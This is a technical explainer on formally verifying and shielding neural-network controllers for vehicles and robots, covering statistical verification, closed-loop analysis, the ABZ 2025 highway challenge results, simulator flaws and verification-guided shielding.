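For R = 99.5 percent and α = 99.9 percent, a single box requires 1,379 samples, and 10,000 boxes require about 3,200 each. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

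The theorem also guarantees that the list covers much of the safe set. If the safe set divides into boxes at least k times as wide as ε in every direction, and each of the d inputs is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the listed boxes cover at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe set. For the ego car, seven rounds of cuts produce pieces 1.26 metres long. The shorter safe stretch, from 38.75 to 55 metres, is at least 12 pieces long, so the guaranteed coverage is 10/12, or 83 percent. If the samples classify every piece correctly, the list covers 99 percent.

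The coverage guarantee holds only if R is greater than 1 − εᵈ. With one input and seven rounds of cuts, R must be above 99.2 percent, so 99.5 percent is enough. With five inputs and R = 99.5 percent, ε would have to exceed about 0.35 of each input's range. No box could then be three times as wide as ε, so the formula gives no guarantee. The other half of the theorem, which limits the unsafe share of each listed box, does not have this problem.

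In the experiments, the lists still covered most of the safe set:

| Network | Safe boxes listed | Share listed as safe | Reference value for the safe share | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2 inputs | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact, 234 minutes) | 0.4 seconds |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% (a million samples) | 61 seconds |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% (a million samples) | 27 seconds |

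For the ACAS Xu network, about 0.75 percent of the inputs were unsafe, but 2.5 percent were missing from the safe list. A shield that stayed on everywhere outside the boxes listed as safe would therefore cover more than three times the unsafe volume. Covering the extra volume uses computing time but does not reduce safety.

### Working backwards from the output

Another way to find the unsafe inputs is to work backwards from the bad output. In the example, the bad output below 68.75 metres is a higher score for "keep speed" than for "brake", which occurs when twice the first neuron's output exceeds the second's. Both neurons are on in this range, so the condition becomes 2(d − 35) > d − 15, or d > 55. The unsafe distances therefore run from 55 to 68.75 metres, and the calculation needed no splits.

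In a larger network, some neurons are on for part of the input set and off for the rest. Each on-off pattern that occurs has its own linear conditions, and the inputs that satisfy them form a region with flat sides. The unsafe set is the union of these regions, and there may be very many of them. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can construct this set exactly for a network that violates its property, according to Kaulen and colleagues. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, avoids the large number of regions by repeatedly shrinking a simpler shape around the unsafe inputs. This shape may include some safe inputs, but it always contains every unsafe one. That is the better kind of error for a shield, because a missed unsafe input could cause a crash, while a wrongly included safe one only triggers an unnecessary check.

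### What the size of a region shows

Marzari and colleagues interpret the violation rate as the probability of breaking the property when inputs are drawn uniformly from P, but inputs in traffic are not uniformly distributed. The example network accelerates beyond 95 metres and brakes below 55, so an ego car following a steady lead car will spend most of its time between those distances. If its distance is spread evenly from 55 to 95 metres, it is in the unsafe region 34 percent of the time, four times the violation rate. At one decision a second, the network would take about 1,200 unsafe actions an hour. Any of these can lead to a crash if the lead car brakes hard at the wrong moment.

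A second network might wrongly keep its speed at distances of 38.75 to 60 metres but brake from 60 to 90. It is probably safer than the first on an ordinary drive, even though its violation rate is higher, at 13 percent. Behind a steady lead car, it brakes long before it reaches its unsafe region, so it mostly enters that region after another car cuts in. It still needs a shield for those cut-ins.

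The rate also depends on the range the engineer chose to analyse. If P extended to 400 metres, the first network's rate would fall from 8.5 to 3.8 percent without any change in its behaviour. If P covered only the distances at which some action is unsafe, from 38.75 to 89.15 metres, the rate would be 27 percent. Violation rates are therefore comparable only between networks analysed on the same input set. They are even less informative for networks that receive camera images, because almost all possible combinations of pixels are noise that no camera would record.

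Corsi, Amir and colleagues showed how misleading the size of the unsafe region can be. They trained 25 agents to cross a grid with obstacles and tested each over about 120,000 moves without a collision. ProVe still found that between 0.05 and 0.09 percent of the analysed inputs were unsafe. If even a tenth of the test inputs had been spread evenly over the analysed set, several would have been unsafe. When the researchers started the agents close to the unsafe inputs, between 1.1 and 2.1 percent of the runs ended in a collision.

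The effect was larger in a simulated robot-navigation task, where agents that normally collided in 1 to 2 percent of runs did so in 17 to 23 percent when they started near their own unsafe inputs. They collided in only 1 to 3 percent when they started near the unsafe inputs of a different agent trained the same way. The unsafe regions are therefore specific to each network. They also moved during training, even between versions only 20 episodes apart, so an engineer who retrains a network has to compute a new map.

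An unsafe input region differs from a set of dangerous states. At 60 metres, braking would keep the car safe, so an unsafe action there is the network's error, whereas at 30 metres no network could guarantee safety. P therefore starts at 38.75 metres in the example. If it started at 5 metres, the verifier would count every action below 38.75 metres as unsafe, including braking, and the violation rate would mix the network's errors with situations that no controller can make safe.

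Sensor errors enlarge the unsafe input region. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres, a reading of 70 metres may mean a true distance of 68, so the region extends to 70.75 metres.

### Following the car through the loop

Whether a car enters an unsafe region depends on its motion as well as its network. Closed-loop verification therefore starts with a set of states, bounds the network's output for all of them, and calculates the states the car could be in when the controller next runs. The result becomes the starting set for the next cycle. If no state in any of these sets breaks the safety property, the system is safe for the period under study.

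Errors accumulate over successive control cycles. Suppose the ego car follows at between 58 and 62 metres, both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the lead car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the ego car holds its speed for one second, the distance is then between 54 and 62 metres and the lead car's speed is between 22 and 30 m/s. A verifier that stores only these limits must also consider a lead car at 62 metres and 22 m/s, which is impossible because the distance can only have stayed at 62 metres if the lead car did not brake. Each further cycle adds more impossible combinations, until the verifier's set of states may include a collision that could never happen.

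*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to verify a realistic car in this way. The small racing car had to drive along a corridor and around a corner. Its network received distances from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures with laser rays, and controlled only the steering. The property to verify was that the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. The researchers had to divide the starting positions, a strip 20 centimetres wide, into pieces of 5 millimetres or less, and verifying a single piece typically took between one and six hours.

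The LiDAR supplied 1,081 rays, but the verifier could handle only about 40. Wherever a ray might hit either of two walls, the verifier had to follow both possibilities, so the work grew exponentially with the number of rays. In most cases, analyzing the network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and the rest went into the car's motion and the corridor's geometry.

Ivanov and colleagues then tested twelve of the controllers, ten of which they had verified, on the real car. The verified controllers completed 90 of 100 runs without hitting a wall when most of the reflective surfaces were covered, and 64 in the original corridor. The proofs were correct for the model, in which every ray returned the distance to a wall. In reality, some rays bounced off shiny surfaces, and the network received readings as if there were no obstacle. One of the two controllers that the verifier had failed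 to prove safe completed all ten of its runs in the covered corridor.

Six years later, verifying a simple car-following problem takes seconds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four closed-loop verifiers on twelve problems, including adaptive cruise control. In that problem, the ego car starts between 79 and 100 metres behind the lead car at about 30 m/s, and the lead car then slows down. The ego car's network has five layers of 20 neurons and runs every tenth of a second. All four tools proved that the ego car keeps the required distance for the next five seconds, and the slowest took 3.2 seconds. The fastest took 0.12 seconds, but it treated the network as running continuously.

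The problem is much easier than an emergency stop. The lead car brakes at only about 2 m/s², compared with 8 m/s² in the running example, and is still travelling at roughly 23 m/s when the analysis ends. The starting speeds vary by 0.2 m/s. An engineer would need many such proofs, for other speeds and harder braking, to cover all of car following.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers can handle larger networks when the question covers less of the input space. The largest network in the 2025 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the questions about it concerned small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. Another set of problems required proofs over the whole state space of a controlled system, for networks with between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

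Another set of problems reduces the number of inputs for a camera-based system. A generator network produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead of the ego car, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Together they have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which are the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so its usefulness on the road depends on how closely those images resemble real ones.

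Verifiers have also become much faster. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days and some checks never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check. These networks, with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, are tiny compared with NVIDIA's driving models.

Closed-loop tools are limited to smaller networks. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the controllers in the 2026 comparison had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools could solve almost the same set of problems as in 2025. Computing time varied greatly even among small networks. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle on its way to a goal, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training, but only 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points.

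## A highway case study in which one formula serves as shield and test

For the ABZ 2025 conference, held in Düsseldorf that June, Michael Leuschel and two colleagues challenged other researchers to stop a car with a neural network controller from colliding on a simulated highway. They supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and several trained networks. The conference proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (Leuschel and Ishikawa, 2025), contain five case study papers.

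On the challenge's single-lane highway, the ego car can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. A multi-lane version adds lane changes. According to Bombarda and colleagues, the network receives the positions and speeds of the ego car and of up to four cars within 200 metres ahead. The challenge includes two agents for each version. Training rewarded the "base" agent for speed and for keeping right and penalised it for collisions, while it rewarded the "adversarial" agent for colliding.

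One entry, *On the road again safely* (2025), uses statistical model checking, which draws conclusions from simulated runs, to study how well the agents cope with disturbances. Prebet and colleagues instead started from a mathematical proof and derived from it a single formula, which they used both to build shields and to test networks.

### From a proof to a formula

An engineer who proves one particular controller safe has to redo the proof whenever the controller changes. Prebet and colleagues therefore prove the safety of a control envelope, a rule that gives the controller many permitted actions to choose from in each state. The proof covers any controller that stays within the envelope.

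They introduce the idea with a car on a line that must stay at positive positions, p > 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits every velocity for which p + Tv > 0. With p at 20 metres and T at one second, the car may even drive backwards at 15 m/s, because it will still be at 5 metres when the controller runs again. The statement to prove is

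T > 0 and p > 0 → [(choose v with p + Tv > 0; drive for at most T seconds)*] p > 0.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the asterisk allows any number of repetitions. The proof works by induction. If p is positive at the start of a cycle, it stays positive throughout, so the next cycle also starts with a positive p. A condition that every cycle preserves is called a loop invariant. Because the proof covers any number of cycles, the guarantee holds however long the trip lasts. The closed-loop verifiers in the 2026 comparison, by contrast, covered five seconds of car following.

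For the highway, the invariant is the condition for a safe following distance. The envelope permits any acceleration that preserves this condition and otherwise requires the ego car to brake. Prebet and colleagues wrote the proofs in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine controller decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic, checks all of them in about three minutes.

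The proof does not yet concern any neural network. ModelPlex connects the two by turning an envelope into a formula over the values before and after a controller's decision. If the formula is true for a given decision, the envelope permits that decision. For the car on the line, the formula requires the controller to leave the position unchanged, reset its clock and choose a new velocity v⁺ with p + Tv⁺ > 0.

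The highway network outputs three scores instead of an acceleration. The researchers therefore wrote a second envelope for the scores and proved that it permits no behaviour that the original forbids. In the notation of the car-following example, let D be the distance beyond which braking is safe. For an ego car inside the safe set, the simplified formula is then true in three cases:

- "Brake" has the highest score.
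- "Keep speed" has the highest score and d > D + v_e T.
- "Accelerate" has the highest score and d > D + (v_e T + aT²/2)(1 + a/b).

With both cars at 30 m/s, these conditions give the thresholds of 68.75 and 89.15 metres. Braking needs no further condition because d is greater than D everywhere in the safe set.

### Three ways to use the formula

At each control step, VeriPhy checks the network's decision against the formula and overrides it by braking if the formula is false. The original VeriPhy also generates machine code with a proof that the computer's arithmetic is correct. Prebet and colleagues used a Python version without that guarantee.

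Justified Speculative Control (JSC) uses the formula to restrict the network's choice. It evaluates the formula for all three actions and takes the permitted action with the highest score. JSC is therefore a pre-shield, while VeriPhy is a post-shield with a fixed fallback.

JSC normally also checks whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and it intervenes only if they do. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched JSC off in most states. The researchers replaced it with a simpler check that tests only whether the car is in the safe set. They also had to loosen the speed limits in that check, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

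VerSAILLE applies the formula before the drive, to check whether the network's decision makes it false for any input in the safe set. If a verifier proves that no such input exists, the network needs no shield to stay within the envelope in the situations the model covers. If one does exist, the network chooses an unsafe action in a state where braking would have kept the car safe.

### How NCubeV lists the counterexamples

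Most verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed logical form, so they cannot handle the squared speeds in VerSAILLE's question. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced both VerSAILLE and a verifier for such questions, NCubeV, which the paper calls N3V. It works in four steps:

1. Replace each curved condition with straight-line bounds, chosen so that no real violation can escape.
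2. Cut the input space into pieces, so that each piece poses a question with only linear conditions.
3. Use an existing verifier to list all regions in which the network may violate these conditions. Within each region, every neuron has a fixed on-off state.
4. In each region, replace the network with the linear function it computes there, and check the original curved condition exactly. Discard the region if it contains no real violation.

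The ego car's braking distance shows why the exact check is necessary. At 5 m/s², it is v²/10, or 40 metres from 20 m/s and 90 metres from 30 m/s. A straight line between these two values overestimates the distance at speeds in between, giving 65 metres instead of 62.5 at 25 m/s. If both cars drive at 25 m/s, keeping speed is safe when the gap is above 53.4 metres, but the line raises this threshold to 55.9. A network that kept its speed at a gap of 55 metres but braked at shorter gaps would cause a false alarm in step 3, which step 4 would remove.

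Teuber and colleagues needed this step for one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks they studied. The network was safe for the flights under analysis, but the straight-line bounds alone produced false counterexamples. The division into pieces also saves work. For the same application, NCubeV produced 19,000 separate questions, whereas simpler rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion.

A region stays on the list if it contains at least one real violation, so it may include some safe inputs near a curved boundary. Together, the regions contain every unsafe input in the analysed set. The boxes in ε-ProVe's list, by contrast, carry a statistical guarantee.

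Listing every counterexample takes longer than finding one. For one aircraft network, NCubeV found the first counterexample in under three minutes but took almost five and a half hours to list all 49,428 regions. In the worst case, the running time doubles with each additional neuron. The largest network in the 2024 paper had 270 neurons, and the first highway network of Prebet and colleagues had 512.

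### A network that passed its tests

Prebet and colleagues trained that first network with the challenge's scripts, after changing one setting so that the network's actions matched the specification. It did not crash in any of 1,000 simulated runs in normal traffic.

NCubeV then analysed the case with one car ahead. After 3.6 hours it returned 14,917 counterexample regions, each with a representative input. Simulations based on these inputs produced 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the lead car made an emergency stop. Braking in time would have prevented all of these crashes.

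The researchers also compared the network with and without a shield over 1,000 sampled starting states, all inside the safe set. In the emergency-stop test, the ego car had only its guaranteed minimum braking power.

| Traffic | Measure | No shield | VeriPhy | JSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reward | 17.63 ± 0.21 | 16.72 ± 0.32 | 17.63 ± 0.21 |
| Normal | Runs with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
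| Lead car makes an emergency stop | Reward | 5.44 ± 1.27 | 16.47 ± 0.05 | 16.47 ± 0.05 |
| Lead car makes an emergency stop | Runs with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In normal traffic, VeriPhy reduced the network's reward by about 5 percent, while JSC did not reduce it. This reduction suggests that the network chose unsafe actions even in normal traffic, but they had no consequences because the lead car did not brake hard. JSC could replace an unsafe action with one milder than braking, and it kept the speed constant in 6.3 percent of time steps, which VeriPhy never did.

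The emergency-stop test is more informative about the shields because the unshielded network almost always failed it. Both shields prevented every crash and roughly tripled the reward.

### Retraining on harder cases

Besides the lack of emergency stops and weak brakes in training, the counterexamples led the researchers to a third gap: the runs seemed to start from only a small part of the states that the specification allows. They trained a second network with these changes:

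- Eighty percent of the training runs started inside the safe set.
- At each control step, another car had a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency stop, which it then continued.
- The network had only two layers of 16 neurons, to make verification easier.
- The ego car could always brake at 5 m/s², as hard as the lead car.

The retrained network did not crash in 1,000 sampled runs with a braking lead car, and its average reward was 16.08. Its predecessor had crashed in almost all such runs, but the car it controlled had weaker brakes, so better training may account for only part of the improvement.

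NCubeV nevertheless returned 11,059 counterexample regions after 1.9 hours. This analysis allowed up to four cars ahead and assumed that each additional car was faster than the one behind it. Simulations from the representative inputs led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking lead car.

These figures do not show that the retrained network was worse than the original, because the number of regions depends on how the neurons divide up the input space, and the two analyses covered different numbers of cars and different brakes. The thousands of crashes from selected starting points show that the network can fail in many states where braking would have prevented a crash, but they do not show that crashes are common in traffic.

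The sampled runs missed these failures for two reasons. At 95 percent confidence, 1,000 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.3 percent. That limit holds only for starting states drawn the same way as the sample, and the researchers had thinned out the simulated traffic to find enough suitable starting states.

When both cars can brake equally hard, the safe set contains some very short gaps. If both travel at 30 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², braking is safe whenever their centres are more than 5 metres apart, while keeping speed requires 35 metres. The safe set therefore includes states in which the ego car is one metre behind the lead car's bumper, provided it brakes immediately. A sampler that spaces cars widely will hardly ever produce such a state, but NCubeV covers it along with all the others.

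Teuber and colleagues found a similar problem in a controller that steers an airship through changing winds. The controller performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

### What the list of regions changed

Both highway shields came from the proof, so Prebet and colleagues could have built them before training any network. The shields, including their thresholds and fallback action, would have been the same if NCubeV had found no unsafe regions. Its list of unsafe regions instead helped the researchers find gaps in the training and choose harder cases for the second attempt.

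The retrained network still needs a shield because the list was not empty. If it had been, the network could have driven without one in the situations the proof covers.

The list and the shield do, however, use the same formula. Inside the safe set, VeriPhy overrides the network exactly where the formula is false, and NCubeV's regions contain all those states. An engineer can therefore use the list to predict where the shield will have to act.

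### Two other shields for the same challenge

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) check the network's actions while the car drives. The network ranks its actions from best to worst. At each step, the shield copies the current traffic situation into a formal model and tests the actions in that order. For each one, a model checker searches for a way the situation could become unsafe before the next check. The car carries out the first action for which the search finds none. The search is fast because it looks ahead only to the next check.

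In this shield, "unsafe" means the time to collision with any other vehicle falls below two seconds. Tran and colleagues took the limit from a Japanese safety standard and the United Nations guidelines for collision warnings. They report that the shield effectively prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane highways and made the driving only slightly less efficient.

A check that looks one step ahead gives a lasting guarantee only if the rule it enforces describes a safe set. A two-second time to collision does not, because a lead car that brakes hard can leave the car behind too little room to stop, which is also why automatic emergency braking can come too late. The rule may still work well in traffic like the simulator's, where cars seldom brake hard.

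Bombarda and colleagues tested three sets of rules on the single-lane highway. "Slower" is their basic rule of braking at or below the RSS distance. "SuperSafe" calculates the distance as if the ego car were at top speed and the car ahead were standing still. "Faster" adds a rule to "Slower" that makes the car accelerate when the gap is much larger than necessary. Each combination drove 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds. With one decision a second, the results were:

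| Agent | Rules | Runs with a crash | Average distance | Actions changed | Added computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0 | 0.97 km | – | – |
| Base | SuperSafe | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% | 0.7 s |
| Base | Slower | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% | 2.2 s |
| Base | Faster | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% | 2.4 s |
| Adversarial | None | 50 | 0.08 km | – | – |
| Adversarial | SuperSafe | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% | 1.9 s |
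| Adversarial | Slower | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% | 2.9 s |
| Adversarial | Faster | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% | 2.3 s |

With the rules in place, an agent that had crashed in every run never crashed. However, SuperSafe made the base agent's car stop after about 80 metres. SuperSafe braked so early that the car ahead moved out of view. The rules do not apply when no car is visible, and the base agent then kept slowing down until the car stopped.

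"Faster" solved this problem by making the car speed up. It therefore also replaced safe actions to improve the driving, which a shield normally does not do. This helps explain why it changed 40 percent of the base agent's actions.

The added computing time is mostly between 20 and 30 milliseconds per decision. This includes a web request to a separate program that evaluates the rules, so a version built into the car's software could be faster. Doubling the decision rate roughly doubled the added time per run, to at most about 6 seconds on average.

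On the three-lane highway, Bombarda and colleagues added a rule for returning to the right-hand lane. Across all their experiments, there were 210 crashes without enforcement and one with it. That one happened on the three-lane highway while the adversarial agent was overtaking another car. The agent can observe only the four nearest cars ahead, and these did not include the car in its own lane until the agent had passed another car. By then, making one decision a second, it could not react in time. The crash did not recur when the agent made two decisions a second, including in 50 additional runs.

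*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent shield for highway-env that enforces a fixed distance of 20 metres. Computing the shield in advance took 0.1 to 50 seconds, depending on the number of lanes and on whether the ego car could change its speed. A fixed distance is easy to explain, but the distance a car needs depends on speed. With both cars at 30 m/s and the braking limits of the running example, 20 metres would be far too short.

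The crash counts alone do not show which design is best. The original network of Prebet and colleagues had no crashes in normal traffic even without a shield, so a good result there is little evidence of how a design handles emergency stops. For the single-lane case, their formula has the strongest support, with a proof that covers every permitted braking manoeuvre of the lead car and a test in which that car braked hard.

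### Where the specification and the simulator disagree

The proof applies to the written specification, while the networks learned to drive in the simulator. Prebet and colleagues found several differences between the two:

| | Specification and formal model | Simulator as supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" and "accelerate" | Change the speed in the named direction | Lower or raise a target speed |
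| Cars ahead | May brake at full force at any time | Rarely or never brake hard |
| Ego car's brakes | May deliver only a guaranteed minimum | Always deliver full power |
| Starting states | Any state from which braking prevents a crash | Apparently only a small part of these |
| Motion | Continuous | Calculated in short time steps |

The most surprising difference is that the "brake" action can speed the car up in the supplied configuration. It lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its target is 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. "Accelerate" can likewise make the car slow down. A proof that braking keeps the car safe does not apply to a brake command that can increase its speed, so Prebet and colleagues changed the configuration and trained new networks.

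The same problem affects the rules of Bombarda and colleagues, who used the supplied agents. When their shield slows the car, the braking depends on how far the car's speed is from its target, whereas the RSS formula assumes a guaranteed minimum braking rate. The absence of crashes on the single-lane highway therefore shows that the rules worked in the simulator's traffic, but it does not confirm that the formula's assumptions held.

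Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong because the challenge's document supported that choice. They acknowledge that in other projects the mistake may lie in the model, and that such a document may not exist. They still conclude that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers.

The time steps caused crashes that, according to the proof, braking should have prevented. When the researchers replaced the retrained network's actions with an emergency stop, 181 of the crashes in normal traffic and 40 of those with a braking lead car still occurred.

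The cause was the Euler method, which moves each car at constant speed during a short time step and then updates the speed. A braking car therefore travels slightly too far in every step, and by the time it stops, the total error is half a time step multiplied by its initial speed. Suppose the ego car drives at 30 m/s, the lead car at 10 m/s, and both brake at 5 m/s². Their true stopping distances are 90 and 10 metres, so their centres must start more than 85 metres apart. With ten steps a second, the simulated distances are 91.5 and 10.5 metres, and the required gap grows to 86 metres. If the cars start 85.5 metres apart, they collide in the simulator, although real cars with these brakes would not.

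With 100 steps a second, the required gap in this example falls to 85.1 metres and the collision disappears. When Prebet and colleagues used finer time steps, the unexplained crashes under full braking also disappeared, but almost all the crashes the network had caused remained.

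## Using the map to decide when the shield runs

A shield that checks every action spends most of its time confirming safe ones. If a verifier has already shown that the network acts safely in some parts of the input space, the shield doesn't need to check its actions there. Corsi, Amir and colleagues therefore run the shield only outside those parts, a method they call verification-guided shielding.

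None of the hundreds of agents they analysed was safe on every input, not even the five that had no collision in 100 trials, so they could not pick a network that needs no shield.

### Five steps from a network to a switch

The agent in the two-dimensional world receives eight numbers: the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, its own position and the target's position. It moves in the direction with the highest output, and 0.055 times that output is the length of the step. An output of 0.8 for "up" thus moves it up by 0.044 units. The safety property forbids any step longer than the measured distance in that direction. The method has five steps:

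1. **Split.** The sampling program ε-ProVe cuts the input space into boxes and labels each one as probably safe or as unsafe.
2. **Prove.** Marabou, a verifier that gives exact answers, checks every box labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe list.
3. **Cluster.** A clustering algorithm merges unsafe boxes into fewer, larger regions, which may also take in some safe inputs.
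4. **Encode.** A solver turns the regions into a logical formula and shortens it.
5. **Run.** At each decision, the program looks up the current input. If it lies in an unsafe region, the shield checks the action. Otherwise the action goes straight through.

If clustering puts a safe input into an unsafe region, the shield merely runs when it isn't needed. But if an unsafe input stays on the safe list, the shield doesn't check the network's action there, so the guarantee depends on step 2. That step also took most of the preparation time, averaging about two hours per agent. Sampling took four to eight minutes, and clustering at most about four.

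Clustering is necessary because the unsafe list contained about 60,000 boxes on average. Checking an input against each box in turn takes at least 60,000 comparisons, while the network needs only 448 multiplications. Step 4 should have made the lookup even faster, but it was slightly slower than using the regions directly, so Corsi, Amir and colleagues left it out of their timings.

### What the method saved

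In the two-dimensional world, the guided shield was active for 29 to 45 percent of the decisions and multiplied the running time by 13 to 22, compared with 31 to 40 for the full shield.

In the robot-navigation task, the full shield multiplied the running time by only 4.4 to 4.8, but the savings from running it selectively varied much more. For three of the five agents, the shield was active for 1 to 3 percent of decisions, and the factor fell to between 1.5 and 1.8. For the other two, it was active more than half the time, and the factor fell only to about 3.5. All five had the same architecture and training method and differed only in the random numbers at the start of training, so an engineer can't predict the saving from the task alone.

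The researchers skipped the formal proof in the robot task to save time, so those regions have only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee. With the proof, some boxes would probably have moved to the unsafe list, and the shield would have run a little more often.

A simple formula explains most of these figures. If the network takes time N per decision, the lookup L and the shield S, and the shield is active for a share p of the decisions, the average time is

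N + L + pS.

For the first agent in the two-dimensional world, the full shield made a decision take 40 times as long as the network alone, so the shield costs as much as 39 runs of the network. It was active 28.6 percent of the time. Without the lookup, the formula gives

1 + 0.286 × 39 = 12.2,

and the measured factor was 14.1. The same calculation for all ten agents gives:

| Task | Shield active | Full shield, measured | Guided shield, formula without lookup | Guided shield, measured |
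|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional world | 28.6% | 40.0 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| | 32.4% | 32.5 | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| | 44.5% | 36.3 | 16.7 | 21.5 |
| | 37.6% | 31.1 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| | 33.8% | 35.5 | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| Robot navigation | 61.7% | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| | 53.1% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| | 2.1% | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| | 1.3% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| | 3.4% | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The measured factor is always higher, by about 1 to 5 network runs in the first task and by less than 1 in the second. The lookup presumably accounts for most of the difference, but the difference is only a rough estimate of how long the lookup takes, because the running time also depends on how many steps an agent needs to finish.

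A better map could save more. The third agent's shield was active for 44.5 percent of the decisions but changed only 5.3 percent of the actions. If it had run only for those, the factor would have been about 2.9 plus the lookup, instead of 21.5. Smaller regions would come closer to this, but there would be more of them to search. If the boxes were kept in the order in which ε-ProVe cut them, a program could find the right one by following the cuts, with one comparison for each. In their later work, Corsi, Kim and Fox allow at most 20 successive cuts, so 20 comparisons would be enough however many boxes there are.

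### When the method does not pay

Guided shielding saves time only if the lookup costs less than the shield runs it avoids:

L < (1 − p)S.

Many shields take so little computing time that using the map to skip them would save little. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the shield evaluates a formula that engineers have proved in advance, and it never added more than 15 percent to the computing time during training. Even a perfect map that took no time to consult would have saved at most 13 percent of the total. The shield in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* predicts the next state and evaluates a small network there, without solving an optimisation problem, so it too can easily run at every step.

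The formula also gives an average, but a car must meet a deadline in every control cycle. When the input is in an unsafe region, the network, the lookup and the shield must all finish in time. For the first agent, that adds up to about 42 network runs, compared with 40 for the full shield. The car therefore needs a processor at least as fast as before. Guided shielding can save energy or leave more time for other programs, but a shield that is too slow for the control cycle is still unusable.

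### An illustration with the ego car

This application to the running example is invented and untested. Both cars drive at 30 m/s. The network from the verification example holds its speed when the gap between the cars is 55 to 95 metres, although holding speed is unsafe at gaps up to 68.75 metres.

After six rounds of halving the 38.75–200 metre range, a verifier can prove the network safe from 38.75 to 53.9 metres and from 69.0 to 200 metres. The shield is on between 53.9 and 69.0 metres, and also outside the analysed range, where nothing has been proved.

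The middle stretch is 9.4 percent of the range, but if the distance is spread evenly from 55 to 95 metres, the car spends 35 percent of its time there. For a shield that needs as much computation as the first agent's, the formula gives 1 + 0.35 × 39 = 14.7 plus the lookup, compared with 40 when the shield always runs. But the shield in this example only compares the distance with a threshold, as the lookup does, so the designer should leave it on all the time.

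A map that covers only equal speeds is also not enough. Suppose the ego car is 75 metres behind the lead car with the shield off, and the network keeps the ego car's speed constant while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². One second later, the distance is 71 metres and the lead car is travelling at 22 m/s. According to that map, the network is safe at 71 metres. But keeping speed now requires a distance of 94.75 metres, so the shield has to be on.

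The map must therefore include both speeds. If each of the three inputs has 64 divisions, the lower and upper edges of the unsafe region can pass through 8,000 or more boxes, although the shield's formula still fits on one line.

### A later version for robots with large models

Corsi, Kim and Fox applied the method to controllers that contain large language and vision models. The large model condenses images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network combines this list with readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. The verifier maps only the small network, and the safety property must hold for every list the large model could produce. So even if the large model misreads an image completely, actions in a correctly certified region remain safe.

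The robots broke no safety rule in any of the simulated tests with the shield. Without it, the results were mixed:

| Task | Input volume certified | Episodes with a violation, no shield | Actions replaced by the shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional arena | 99.4% | 0% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
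| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Corsi, Kim and Fox give a limit for how often such a shield can be active. The limit is the uncertified share of the input volume, multiplied by a factor for how unevenly the robot visits the inputs. If it visits all inputs equally often, the factor is 1. For the indoor robot with the off-the-shelf model, the uncertified share is 8.8 percent. If that robot visited some inputs ten times as often as the average, the limit would be 88 percent, which is too high to be useful. The table also shows that volume alone does not determine how often the shield acts, because this robot had a larger certified volume than the one with the custom model, but its shield replaced nine times as many actions. The robot's success rate also fell by 12 points, although the shield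 changed only about one action in 90.

The researchers attribute the low override rates to running the shield selectively. However, an always-on shield enforcing the same property would replace the same actions, because the controller takes no unsafe actions in a correctly certified region. The map helps here by showing developers, before deployment, where the shield may intervene. The paper does not report how much computing time selective shielding saved.

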